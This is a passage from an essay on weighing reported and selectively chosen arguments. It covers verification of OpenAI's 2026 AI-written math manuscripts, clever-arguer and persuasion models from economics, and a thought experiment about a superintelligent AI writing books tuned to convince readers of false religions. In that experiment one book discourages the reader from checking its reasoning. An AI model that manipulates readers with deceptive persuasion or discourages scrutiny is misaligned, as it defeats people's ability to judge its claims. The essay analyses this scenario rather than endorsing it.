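5. They start again with a fresh shuffle and fresh boxes.

If no proper colouring exists, then whatever Alice puts in the boxes, at least one edge has the same colour at both ends. With 100 edges, Bob has at least a 1% chance of picking a bad one each time, so Alice's chance of passing 1,000 rounds is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. If Alice would know a colouring whenever one existed, her success has a likelihood ratio of at least 23,000 in favour of there being one. If Bob initially gave the claim a one-in-a-million chance, he should still be only about 2% confident after the first 1,000 rounds, but another 1,000 successful rounds should raise his confidence to 99.8%.

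All Bob ever sees is two different colours in a random order. He could have produced the same thing at home by picking an edge and writing two different colours at its ends, so the session can't have taught him anything about the colouring. He can't fit the rounds together either, because Alice reshuffles the colours each time. (Over a computer network, encryption takes the place of the boxes, and the secret is as safe as the encryption.)

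The method also works for mathematical proofs. The claim "this theorem has a proof of at most a million lines" can be mechanically turned into a graph that has a proper three-colouring exactly when such a proof exists. The graph would have far more than 100 edges, so Bob would need many more rounds, but in principle Alice could convince him that she had proved the Riemann hypothesis without showing him any of the proof. He would be practically certain that the hypothesis was true but have no idea why.

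Bob can't pass his certainty on. A recording of the session should convince nobody else, since he and Alice could have agreed on the edges beforehand. Anyone who hears about the session from Bob has to decide whether to trust him.

### The OpenAI manuscripts

Reports of actual proofs aren't usually this reliable. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, written by an unreleased model, and withdrew three of them the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others and said an internal audit had found the errors.

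Anyone can download the manuscripts, but for nearly everybody they are still only reports of proofs. Even experts struggle with some of them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems on the list but couldn't understand the paper.

For about 42% of the main results, OpenAI supplied a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some of the proofs to contain errors, perhaps serious ones, and worries mainly about the results without Lean proofs. The three withdrawals out of 722 can't be used to estimate the error rate, because nobody outside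 OpenAI has checked most of the manuscripts. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) worked through 38 of the 372 groups of results, but Xie's aim was to collect new mathematical techniques rather than to certify the proofs.

In the most thorough outside check so far, *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) examined 11 OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in its area. They don't say whether any of these belong to the October release. They used their checker, OSVerify, in which one AI component searches a proof for possible errors and another decides whether each is real and serious. It found a nontrivial mistake in every preprint, and human experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions all survived revision. So a report that "this is a proof" can be false while the theorem is true, and if a good mathematician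 or model announces a theorem, you should usually be more confident of the theorem than of the written proof.

OSVerify, run with deliberately weak models on a set of research-level problems, caught 58% of invalid proofs while rejecting at most 5% of valid ones. If it finds nothing wrong with a proof, the likelihood ratio is therefore 0.95/0.42, or about 2.3, in favour of the proof being valid, which would raise the probability of validity from 50% to 69%. A rejection is much more informative, with a ratio of at least 11.6 in favour of the proof being invalid.

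Repeating an AI check may not help much. An early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years, went through twelve rounds of AI checks before OSVerify found an error. The checkers included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra (*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, 2026). If each round independently missed 42% of invalid proofs, all twelve would miss one only about three times in 100,000. This is a single case, and Nie and colleagues chose it to illustrate their tool, but it suggests that similar models miss the same errors, in which case the twelve reports were little better as evidence than a few would have been.

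A Lean proof nearly eliminates the doubt about the steps, but the theorem in the code may not be the theorem in the announcement. People get this wrong surprisingly often. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 theorems from a leading journal, translated into Lean by hand and then reviewed. An AI audit found mistakes in 11 of the translations (22%), which is disturbing given that they had already passed human review. For another 7, it found that the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. The Lean statement of a famous problem probably gets more scrutiny than these did.

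The written proof may not match the code either. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, with a Lean proof attached. Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the one in the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have come up with two different proofs. If so, one can rely on the code to know whether the result is true, but no computer has checked the argument that readers of the paper have read.

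For about a month, outsiders also knew of a proof they couldn't read. On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics underlying particle physics. It gave the 1,147 pages to a committee of five physicists, who withheld them while they tried to convince themselves that the proof was correct. They released it after complaints. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit objects mostly to OpenAI's account of what it had proved. OpenAI had described one part as giving "a unified completion of the Standard Model", but Woit says that part has nothing to do with the Standard Model because it contains no Higgs field. Nobody could have made that objection from the announcement alone, even if they were certain the proof was valid.

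### Arguments on both sides that one hasn't read

Most disputed claims outside mathematics have arguments but no proof, and an argument can exist for a false claim. People have written serious defences of free will and serious attacks on it, and would have written both whichever side was right. If the probability that somebody has published a serious defence of a claim is 99% when the claim is true and 97% when it is false, learning that a defence exists gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.02. To learn much, you need a report that the defence is better than you would expect if the claim were false.

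In *The Significance of Unpossessed Evidence* (2015), Nathan Ballantyne asks what you should make of all the arguments you know you haven't read. He argues that on many controversial questions, recognising how much relevant evidence you lack gives you a reason to doubt your present view, even if you don't know what is in any of the unread books.

It may seem that nothing follows, since the unread books are probably on both sides and you can't tell which way they would move you. But a confident person who accepts the reflection principle can't be so relaxed. Suppose you are 90% sure that people lack free will, and think there is a 30% chance that the unread literature would bring you down to 50%. Then even if you became completely certain in every other case, you would end up at only 85% on average, so 90% was too high. In general, if your credence is c, the probability that you would end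 up at d or lower, for any d below c, satisfies

$$P(\text{ending at } d \text{ or lower})\ \le\ \frac{1-c}{1-d}$$

Someone who is 90% confident in a view can give at most a 20% chance to being 50% confident or less after reading the arguments, and someone who is 99% confident can give at most 2%. This limit assumes that the reader would weigh the arguments correctly, so it doesn't apply to someone who expects the books to trick her. Otherwise, it seems to me the best reason to take Ballantyne's point seriously. Many people who are 99% sure of a philosophical view have read very little of the other side, and it is hard to see how they could know that the rest has at most a 2% chance of lowering their confidence to 50% or less.

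The same test explains why unread arguments don't undermine every belief. There are books you haven't read arguing that the Earth is flat, but you have excellent reason to expect them to be bad. You can therefore be nearly certain both that the Earth is round and that the books wouldn't change your mind. Unread arguments are a problem when you expect them to be about as good as the ones that persuaded you.

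The number of unread arguments matters less than how you came to read the others. Suppose 100 arguments bear on a question, and each has an independent 60% chance of favouring the true side. You start at 50%, read ten of them, and find that eight favour the claim. Each argument multiplies or divides your odds by 1.5, so you should be 92% confident. If the ten were a random sample, the ninety unread arguments don't change that figure, though reading them would probably make you much surer one way or the other. But if a teacher who believes the claim chose the ten, you might have expected eight favourable ones even if the claim were false. Few people choose their reading on free will or God at random, so Ballantyne's conclusion often holds, but mainly because their reading is a poor sample.

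In *Counterfactual Philosophers* (2014), Ballantyne extends the worry to arguments that don't exist. He considers the people who could have become philosophers but didn't, and who would have produced objections and theories nobody has thought of. If good new objections have kept turning up whenever more people worked on a question, you can expect that there are others nobody has found, and those also limit how confident you can be. The mere possibility of an argument isn't a reason for doubt, since someone could have made bad arguments for anything.

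You could instead ask people who have read more than you have. In a survey that David Bourget and David Chalmers ran in 2009, about 15% of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards theism, but over 70% of specialists in the philosophy of religion did. The specialists have presumably read far more of the arguments about God. They are also more likely to have believed in God before they read any of them, and we can't tell from the survey whether the arguments or the earlier belief explains the difference.

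## Arguments chosen by someone who wants to persuade

A teacher who assigns only the arguments for her own view of free will may not mean to mislead anyone. An advocate is someone who would argue for a claim whether or not it was true, as barristers, lobbyists and salesmen do for a living. You can still learn from an advocate, but usually less than you would from a merely curious person who told you the same things.

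In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) returns to a problem from one of his earlier essays. Two sealed boxes are up for auction, and one contains a diamond. Some signs help indicate which one, though none is perfectly reliable. For example, boxes with diamonds are more likely than empty boxes to have a blue stamp. A clever arguer offers his services to the two owners, and the owner of box B bids higher. The arguer writes his conclusion, that box B contains the diamond, at the bottom of a sheet of paper. Then he fills the space above with every sign that favours B and leaves out every sign that favours A.

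His bottom line is evidence only of who paid him more. A curious inquirer would list all the signs before writing down a probability, so her bottom line would depend on the signs.

Suppose you can't inspect the boxes yourself, and the law forbids the arguer to say anything false. Each sign he mentions is real evidence for box B, so it seems you have to update on all of them. But then he could convince you of anything, if there are enough signs to choose from.

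The solution in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* is to update on the fact that he chose to mention the sign, and not just on the sign. Take a coin that is equally likely to be biased towards heads, so that it lands heads 2/3 of the time, or biased towards tails to the same degree. Somebody flips it ten times and tells you that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky points out that the probability of a heads bias could now be almost anything, because it depends on how she chose which flips to report:

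- If she decided in advance to report those three flips whatever they showed, each head doubles the odds, and the probability is 89%.
- If she reports every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the probability is 6%.
- If she wants you to believe in a heads bias and picked three heads at random, you have learned only that there were at least three. This happens 99.7% of the time with a heads bias and 70% of the time with a tails bias, so the likelihood ratio is 1.4 and the probability is 59%.

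The Monty Hall problem works the same way. You pick one of three doors, one of which hides a prize, and the host opens door 2, which has nothing behind it. If he always opens an empty door that you didn't pick, you should switch. If he always opens door 2, whatever is behind it, switching makes no difference. And if he opens a door only when you have picked the prize, you should keep your door.

### The servant and the coin

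A commenter on *On self-deception* gave a more extreme example. You have a coin that is either fair or biased to land heads twice as often as tails. You tell your servant to toss it a million times, write down the results, and then pick out a sequence that is 1.58 times as probable with the biased coin as with the fair one. He reports "HHTH".

This sequence has the ratio you asked for:

$$\frac{P(\text{HHTH}\mid\text{biased})}{P(\text{HHTH}\mid\text{fair})}=\frac{(2/3)^3\times(1/3)}{(1/2)^4}=\frac{0.0988}{0.0625}=1.58$$

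If he had tossed the coin four times and told you all the results, you should have raised your probability that it is biased from 50% to 61%. But a million tosses of either coin would almost certainly contain a sequence like this, so you should stay at 50%. You have learned something, since he could have said "THHH" instead, but nothing about the bias. The servant has a record that settles the question, because it contains about 500,000 heads if the coin is fair and about 667,000 if it is biased.

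You could have learned which coin it was by giving him a different instruction. Suppose you ask for the longest run of heads, and he reports a run of 20. In a million tosses, the longest run is usually about 19 or 20 with the fair coin and about 32 with the biased one. If 20 is the longest he can find, the coin is almost certainly fair, even though a particular 20 tosses are 315 times as likely to be all heads with the biased coin as with the fair one.

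A user called "g" stated the general rule in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. You should compare the arguer's case with the case you would expect *this* arguer to make if the evidence were evenly balanced. If his case is better than that, you should become more confident of his conclusion, and if it is worse, less confident. In terms of likelihood ratios, the number to use is

$$\frac{P(\text{this arguer produces a case this good}\mid H)}{P(\text{this arguer produces a case this good}\mid \text{not-}H)}$$

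### What to believe while he is still talking

Another commenter thought you should lower your probability as soon as you know a clever arguer is about to speak, to allow for the biased case you will hear. Yudkowsky disagreed. He thought your probability should start at 50%, rise with each point the arguer makes, and drop sharply when the arguer says "Therefore", because you then know that the arguer has no more points.

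The ten coin flips show how large this drop can be. Suppose the arguer wants you to believe the coin is biased towards heads, and he reads out the heads one at a time until he runs out.

| Heads he has reported | Probability of a heads bias, if he may have more | Probability if he then stops |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59% | 6% |
| 4 | 69% | 20% |
| 5 | 81% | 50% |
| 6 | 91% | 80% |
| 7 | 97% | 94% |

If lightning strikes the arguer after the fifth head, you should stay at 81%, because you learn nothing from the interruption about how many heads he had left. This was g's objection to lowering your probability in advance. If lightning strikes when he has only announced what he will argue for, you should still be at about 50%.

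You can often judge before hearing all the arguments. As g also noted, people seldom begin with their worst ones, so several weak arguments at the start are already a bad sign.

You need to know whose side the arguer is on. One commenter pointed out that the owner of box A could secretly pay the arguer to make a terrible case for box B. If that might have happened, a bad case for B is weaker evidence against B, and may be no evidence at all.

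### How good the arguer is

How much a convincing case is worth depends on how often the arguer could have made one for a false claim. Here are made-up figures for three arguers, each defending a claim that you initially think is 20% likely:

| Arguer | Convincing case if H is true | Convincing case if H is false | Likelihood ratio if he succeeds | Likelihood ratio if he fails | Your probability if he succeeds | Your probability if he fails |
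|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60% | 10% | 6 | 0.44 | 60% | 10% |
| Skilled | 95% | 70% | 1.4 | 0.17 | 25% | 4% |
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 1 | he never fails | 20% | – |

The weak arguer's success is good evidence because he would rarely have managed it for a false claim. The skilled arguer's success is only weak evidence for the claim, but his failure is strong evidence against it. The likelihood ratio for his failure is 0.05/0.3, or 1/6, so it divides your odds by 6. The perfect arguer's case is not evidence either way. A commenter on *On self-deception* said that it is better to hear the truth from a child than from an orator if both present the same evidence, because the orator's skill makes it harder to tell how much of your conviction comes from the evidence.

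dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, objects to the idea that arguments for a predetermined conclusion are worthless. For many false claims, an arguer with ordinary resources can't make a convincing case, so if he does make one, that is some evidence for the claim. The post adds that if people can easily convince you of false things, you are convinced by the wrong things.

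This doesn't conflict with what Yudkowsky says about the boxes. The arguer's being on B's side is evidence only of who hired him, but his finding a good case for B may be evidence about the boxes. In the table, dkl9 is right about the weak and skilled arguers but wrong about the perfect one.

A weak argument from a skilled arguer can count against a claim that you already doubt. Psychologists use the term "backfire effect" for cases where people hear an argument against their belief and end up holding the belief more strongly. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* uses a statistical model to show that this response, usually considered irrational, can be rational. The model treats each argument as a data point scattered around an average. If someone arguing for a lower estimate has held back their weaker points, even a point below your current estimate can be a reason to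 raise it. For the same reason, you may be right to become more confident in your view if a gifted opponent offers you a mediocre objection.

*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* warns against using "that argument was filtered" to dismiss anything you dislike. If a contrary argument annoys you, you are probably familiar with the dispute and already know the best arguments for your own side, so the arguer's silence about them gives you no reason to think there are others. The facts he mentioned still count, so a blue stamp on box B remains evidence for B. Selection matters most when you are new to a question and have heard only one side.

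You also need to know how people in a given role select what they say. Robin Hanson asked in the comments what filters doctors, lawyers, parents, lovers and teachers typically apply, but nobody in the thread had figures.

### When an arguer falls silent

The economist Bryan Caplan applied this reasoning to his friends in a 2019 post on Econlib. He thinks that when somebody sends you an article supporting a claim, you should ask whether the evidence is stronger or weaker than you expected. One of the cleverest people he knows often sends him links in favour of "social justice". Caplan finds the arguments so mediocre that they have lowered his opinion of the movement. He reasons that if even this friend can't defend it well, it probably has no good defence.

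If the friend stopped sending links, he might have given up on Caplan, or he might have run out of evidence. Caplan infers that silence is, on average, an admission of defeat. Both sides therefore have a reason to keep arguing forever, so that they don't appear to have run out of evidence. He suggests you can escape this by getting a reputation for speaking only when you have something new to say. People will then take your silence to mean you have finished making your case.

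Several readers objected. One said that when he stops arguing with his three-year-old daughter, it isn't because she has the better argument. Peter Gerdes's two objections were more serious. First, people on social media seldom make the best case they can, because they are often trying to impress their allies, so you can't infer much from a bad argument there about what good arguments exist. Second, if you weren't expecting a study at all, its appearance may support a claim even if it is weaker than most studies that support such claims. You have to compare your expectations with everything that happened, including the fact that somebody had a study to send.

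A third reader, Kevin Jackson, thought that a mediocre argument from a brilliant person should lower your opinion of the person and raise your opinion of the claim. He is right about the person. Suppose you think your friend is equally likely to be the weak arguer from the table or the skilled one. If he fails to convince you, the probability that he is skilled should drop from 50% to 24%, and the probability of the claim should drop from 20% to 9%. If you were sure he was skilled, the probability of the claim should drop to 4%. Your doubt about his skill makes the drop smaller, but his failure is still evidence against the claim.

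### Withholding evidence that the listener could check

Courts deal with selection by hearing two advocates. As Yudkowsky describes the theory, one side or the other has a motive to present any given piece of evidence, so the court sees all of it. In the coin example, if one advocate reads out all the heads and the other reads out all the tails, you know the whole record. This stops working if the advocates have too little time. If each can mention only three flips, you will hear about three heads and three tails roughly 70% of the time, whichever way the coin is biased.

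Under some conditions, a single advocate will also reveal everything. Economists have studied this with models in which the listener knows the speaker is choosing his words to persuade. Frechette (2017) sorts the main models by whether the listener can verify a message and whether the speaker has committed in advance to a way of reporting.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) models a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. He can withhold any of them, but he can't misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can see a demonstration or because the law requires truth in advertising. The buyer decides how much to buy, and the salesman wants her to buy as much as possible. Milgrom proves that when each responds sensibly to the other, the salesman discloses everything that matters to her decision. Milgrom credits essentially the same argument to Sanford Grossman.

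To see why, suppose that products have quality ratings from 1 to 10, all equally common, and that each seller can show his certificate or hide it. If every seller hid it, buyers would assume an average quality of 5.5, so sellers with a 6 or more would do better to show theirs. Buyers would then know that a hidden rating is between 1 and 5, with an average of 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 would show theirs too. The hidden ratings would then run from 1 to 3, with an average of 2, so sellers with a 3 would show theirs, followed by sellers with a 2. In the end, only sellers with a 1 have nothing to gain by showing their certificates, and buyers correctly assume that any hidden rating is a 1.

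The result depends on the buyer knowing that there is something to hide. Milgrom says that the buyer must, in effect, be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Suppose instead that half the sellers never had their product rated, and buyers can't tell which. Sellers with a rating of 5 or more still show it, but those with a rating of 4 or less can pass as unrated, and buyers will assume that silent sellers' products have an average quality of 4.6. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) lists other obstacles, including the cost of disclosure and listeners who are too naive to be suspicious. It focuses on people who don't gain from revealing everything even if they have nothing bad to hide. For example, a customer who proves to a monopolist how much she would pay will be charged exactly that.

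How much a published drug trial should persuade you depends on what you know about how it was selected. Suppose a trial comes out positive 80% of the time if a drug works and 10% of the time if it doesn't. A company runs ten trials and publishes one positive result if it gets any. It will almost always get one if the drug works, but it will also get one 65% of the time if the drug is useless, so the published trial has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5, compared with 8 for a trial that wasn't selected. If you instead know that the company ran ten trials and published every positive result, a single publication means that the other nine failed, and the drug is almost certainly useless.

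Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few pieces of data. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and she assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one he reported. It is sensible to read a short book by an advocate in the same way, since the arguments he left out are probably no better than the weakest one he included.

### Talk that costs nothing

In Milgrom's model the salesman can't lie, whereas in cheap talk the speaker can say anything without penalty and the listener can't check it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes the two cases as the extremes of a continuum.

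Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied an informed speaker and a listener whose interests partly overlap. They found that the speaker can convey only which of several ranges the truth falls in, and that he can convey more when their interests are closer.

For example, suppose a department knows how much money its project needs, and any amount from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The finance office wants to give exactly what the project needs, but the department always wants 10 more. If the office believed exact figures, the department would exaggerate every time. The department can credibly say only whether the project needs less or more than 30, and the office will then give it 15 or 65. A department that needs exactly 30 would like to have 40, which is 25 away from both amounts, so it has no reason to prefer either message. Departments that need less prefer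 to admit it, because 15 is closer than 65 to what they want. If the department wanted only 5 more than it needed, it could credibly distinguish three ranges.

An advocate's bare report that an argument exists is cheap talk when you can't check it and he loses nothing by lying. Cheap talk carries no information if he wants the same yes or no from you whatever the truth is (Wolitzky 2024, *Lecture 4*). If saying "there is an excellent argument for H" made you more likely to accept H, he would say it whether or not it was true, so you should ignore it.

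Such an advocate can still be informative about things he doesn't care about. Wolitzky describes a seller who has two goods and wants you to buy one, but doesn't care which. He has no reason to lie about which is better, so you can believe him, and in Wolitzky's example his advice raises the probability that you buy something from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, you might reasonably trust a missionary to tell you which defence of his religion is best, but not whether that defence is any good.

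### The prosecutor

An advocate can also influence what evidence exists. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) opens with the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and she considers the two mistakes equally bad, so she convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to order and whom to question, but he has to report the full result honestly.

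The judge would acquit everyone without an investigation, and would convict only the guilty 30% after a perfect one. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, that is all 30 of the guilty and 30 of the 70 innocent. Each of these 60 defendants is therefore 50% likely to be guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them.

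Nobody has deceived her, since she knows how and why the prosecutor designed the investigation, and she updates correctly. The incriminating result has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, so it raises her probability of guilt from 30% to 50%. The other result lowers it to 0%, and the average over the 100 cases is still 30%, as it must be. But the evidence has no value for her decisions. With the investigation she is right in 70 cases out of 100, the same number as if she had acquitted everybody.

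The prosecutor needs to know how many defendants are guilty and how sure the judge must be to convict. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) drops the first assumption and supposes that he knows only how often the court convicts. Robertson points out that the two mistakes aren't equally bad, because people think it worse to convict the innocent, but finds that the prosecutor gains from persuasion even when the judge feels this very strongly. If she convicted only when at least 90% sure of guilt, for instance, he could get 33 convictions instead of 60, which is still more than 30. But if he underestimated her caution, and designed the investigation for a judge who convicts at 50% when she required 60%, he would get no convictions.

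The prosecutor also has to be unable to hide or alter a result. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a report is official with some probability, and otherwise says whatever the sender wants. If the prosecutor could replace the report with "guilty" more than 3/7 of the time, the judge would never convict anyone, even if the official investigation were perfect. The power to lie would then hurt him, because she would not believe him even when he was telling the truth.

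### What an advocate's argument is worth if you can check it

If a source reports a good argument only when there is one, the report is as strong as the argument itself, just as with the clerk who never misreads a printout. If an advocate claims to have a good argument whether or not he has one, his report has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it gives you no evidence either way. If he then shows you the argument, and you can reliably tell good arguments from bad ones, you get the full evidence the argument provides.

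Even reliable checking may not be enough. In the trial example, you could have verified every number in the published trial and still been misled about the drug, because the company had run nine other trials and not published them. Checking works best on arguments that contain everything relevant to their conclusion, such as mathematical proofs.

It also works less well if you sometimes misjudge arguments. For the reader who misjudges 30% of them, a convincing argument had a likelihood ratio of 1.8, but that assumed nobody had chosen it with him in mind. An advocate who has no good argument will look for a bad one whose flaw this reader is unlikely to notice. If the advocate finds bad arguments that convince the reader 50% of the time instead of 30%, the ratio drops to 1.3. If they convince him 70% of the time, as often as good ones do, the ratio drops to 1, and the reader learns nothing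 about H from the book beyond what he learned from its title.

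## A book written to convince its reader by a superintelligent author

The AI in the library is an extreme version of the advocate who picks arguments to suit a particular reader. You have thrown the dice, read the Zoroastrian book, and now feel almost certain that Zoroastrianism is true. You also remember that you would have felt just as certain of another religion if the dice had fallen differently.

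One commenter on *On self-deception* thought that you should go back to believing exactly what you did before. If you were sure that the book would contain very compelling evidence whether or not Zoroastrianism was true, then finding such evidence in it has a likelihood ratio of 1. In much of the thread, commenters try to avoid this conclusion.

### The friend who saw a UFO

Another commenter compared the AI's book to a friend's story about seeing a UFO. If you aren't sure about UFOs or about your friend, his story should make you more inclined to think both that UFOs exist and that he is lying or gullible. But if you already know that he is an insane liar, that fully explains the story, and you have no more reason to believe in UFOs than before. Likewise, a brilliant argument can mean that its conclusion is true or that its author can argue brilliantly for anything. You already know that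 the AI can do this, so its book is poor evidence for its conclusion.

This is called explaining away. When either of two causes could have produced an observation, learning that one was present removes some or all of the support the observation gave to the other.

Suppose an ordinary author produces a case as good as this one with a probability of 0.5 if the claim is true and 0.01 if it is false. Let q be the probability that the author isn't ordinary and could produce such a case for anything. The likelihood ratio of the case is then

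$$\frac{q+0.5\,(1-q)}{q+0.01\,(1-q)}$$

| Chance that the author can argue for anything (q) | Likelihood ratio of the case | Probability of a claim that started at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 34% |
| 0.01 | 25 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 4.9% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5% |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.05% |
| 1 | 1 | 1% |

Even a slight suspicion of the author greatly weakens the evidence. If an ordinary author would fool you only 1% of the time, a 1% chance that the author has unlimited skill about doubles the probability that a false claim would come with a case this good. The likelihood ratio can never exceed 1/q, where q is the probability that the author has unlimited skill, however rarely ordinary authors fool you.

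If q is 0.1, your probability that the author can argue for anything should also rise from 10% to 88% when you read the case. If you then learned that he was ordinary, your probability for the claim should rise from 4.9% to 34%, and if you learned that he could argue for anything, it should fall back to 1%. Explaining away works in the other direction too. If you learned from an independent source that the claim was true, its truth would help explain the case, and your probability that the author could argue for anything should fall to 18%.

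The commenter added that nobody is ever completely sure an author has unlimited skill, so a great argument must always raise your probability at least a little. That is true of real authors, but when q is 0.9, the argument raises your probability only from 1% to 1.05%.

### Whether the truth is easier to argue for

The user who wrote the post objected that a liar might still have seen a UFO, and that if UFOs appeared mostly to liars, you couldn't ignore the friend's story. But in that case, knowing that he is a liar already gives you evidence that he has seen one, before he says anything. If he would have told the story whether or not he had seen one, you learn nothing more by hearing it.

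The user's better objection was that even a superintelligence should find it easier to argue for something true. The convert in the dialogue mentions a book about Gödel's theorem. Its author set out to convince him, started from the conclusion and left out every objection, yet the conclusion was correct. That book was good evidence because readers could check the steps and nobody could have written an equally convincing one for the opposite conclusion, whereas the AI could have written one for Zoroastrianism. If each book in the library has at least a 95% chance of convincing you, the likelihood ratio of being convinced is at most 1/0.95, or about 1.05, however much easier the AI finds it to defend the truth. You would learn more if the book failed to convince you. If books for true religions failed 1% of the time and books for false ones 5%, a failure should divide your odds that the religion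 is true by 5.

The user also relied on the stipulation that each book is as likely to be honest as its religion is to be true. Since that probability is above zero, the user concluded that nobody could say before reading the Zoroastrian book that your probability for Zoroastrianism should stay the same. This doesn't follow. If you start at 1%, then in 1,000 cases like yours the book would be honest in 10 and full of tricks in 990. It would convince you in nearly all 1,000, so the probability that it is honest would still be about 1% after it convinced you.

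The stipulation does help if you can find out more about the book than that it convinced you. Suppose a logician can spot the tricks in 30% of the AI's deceptive books and never sees one in an honest book. If she finds none in yours, you should multiply your odds that it is honest by 1/0.7, or about 1.4. The sceptical friend in the dialogue has a better idea, asking the AI whether the reasoning is sound. The convert replies that, according to the book, Ahura Mazda, the god of Zoroastrianism, wouldn't like him to ask. But an author has much more reason to discourage that question if its argument is unsound. If you think the AI would put such a prohibition in 10% of its honest books and 80% of its deceptive ones, finding it should divide your odds by 8.

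The convert's oddest argument is that the throw was evidence for Zoroastrianism, because Ahura Mazda, if he exists, might have interfered with the dice to gain a worshipper. This is partly right. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that he would interfere if he existed. With twenty books, the probability that the dice select the Zoroastrian one is then 14.5% if he exists and about 5% if he doesn't, so the throw should raise your probability that he exists from 1% to nearly 3%. But you would have this evidence before you opened the book.

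He also compares himself to a lottery winner, since winning is unlikely but does happen to people. But a lottery winner can check the ticket, and people who check losing tickets hardly ever conclude that they have won. If twenty people each read a different book from the library, nearly all of them would think they had won, but at most one would have won.

### Learning what the arguments are

A commenter brought up Fitelson's card example, in which knowing a card's colour is no evidence about whether it is an ace. Perhaps knowing that the Zoroastrian book contains compelling arguments is like knowing that the card is black, and reading them is like seeing that it is the ace of spades. If so, it seems you should change your mind after all.

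Another commenter thought the particular arguments would give you no further evidence. On this view, they support Zoroastrianism only by showing that there are compelling arguments for it, and you already knew there would be, whether or not Zoroastrianism is true. That knowledge screens off the arguments themselves, so you need to know what they are only if you want to judge for yourself how compelling they are. The commenter's example was the servant who picked "HHTH" out of a million coin tosses.

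The first commenter replied that X doesn't obviously screen off the arguments, and in fact it doesn't. The AI uses valid arguments if Zoroastrianism is true and tricks if it is false, so what it writes depends on whether Zoroastrianism is true. Someone who could always tell its valid arguments from its tricks could find out by reading the book. You can't tell them apart, so your only evidence is that the arguments convinced you, which you expected. The servant's report is less informative than the book, because even a perfect reasoner couldn't tell from "HHTH" which coin he had tossed.

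The commenter who had brought up the card then suggested that one book might undermine the others. Suppose the other books all depend on some plausible premise, and the Zoroastrian book contains strong evidence against it. Reading the Zoroastrian book would then make you doubt that the others contain good arguments, so you could no longer dismiss it on the grounds that they were just as good. The reply was that if you were certain all the books were equally strong, nothing in one of them could change that, and if you weren't certain, this was a different and more complicated problem.

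"Equally strong" is ambiguous. It could mean that each book would convince you if you didn't know about the AI, which leaves open what you should believe when you do know. Or it could mean that each book ought to convince you even after you have taken everything into account, but that can't be right, because you would then have to accept twenty incompatible doctrines. On the first meaning, the AI could put an attack on the other books in any of them. If you would expect the Christian book to demolish the Zoroastrian one as thoroughly as the Zoroastrian book demolishes it, neither attack is evidence for either religion.

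You could test this by reading a second book. Take the author who has a 10% chance of being able to argue for anything, and suppose that Zoroastrianism and Christianity each start at 1%. The Zoroastrian book should take you to 4.9% for Zoroastrianism. If the same author's Christian book is equally convincing, you should become 99.8% sure that he can argue for anything, and your probability for Zoroastrianism should fall to 1.04%. (This assumes that an ordinary author's success with one book doesn't affect his chances with the other, except through which religion is true.)

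The convert refuses to read the atheist book because he believes Ahura Mazda would punish him, but he admits that reading it would make him an atheist again. If he is sure of that, he already knows what he would learn about the author from reading it, so he should lower his confidence in Zoroastrianism without opening the book.

### A book that is better than you expected

One commenter proposed a general rule for arguments whose strength you can partly predict. Before you read the book, you allow for the expected strength of its argument and for the unknown evidence on the other side, which roughly cancel in the library. If you expected a likelihood ratio of E and the argument turns out to have a ratio of R, you multiply your odds by R/E. Your confidence rises if the argument is stronger than you expected, falls if it is weaker, and otherwise stays the same. The commenter guessed that E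 should be a geometric mean but didn't work it out.

The rule is right for a report from an honest source, but the geometric mean is the wrong average to use. It amounts to averaging on a logarithmic scale, which gave 2.5 for your colleague's report of a drug trial when the right answer was 3.8. Someone who used it would go from 20% to only 39% after the report, even though he could work out that reading the trial would take him to 49% on average.

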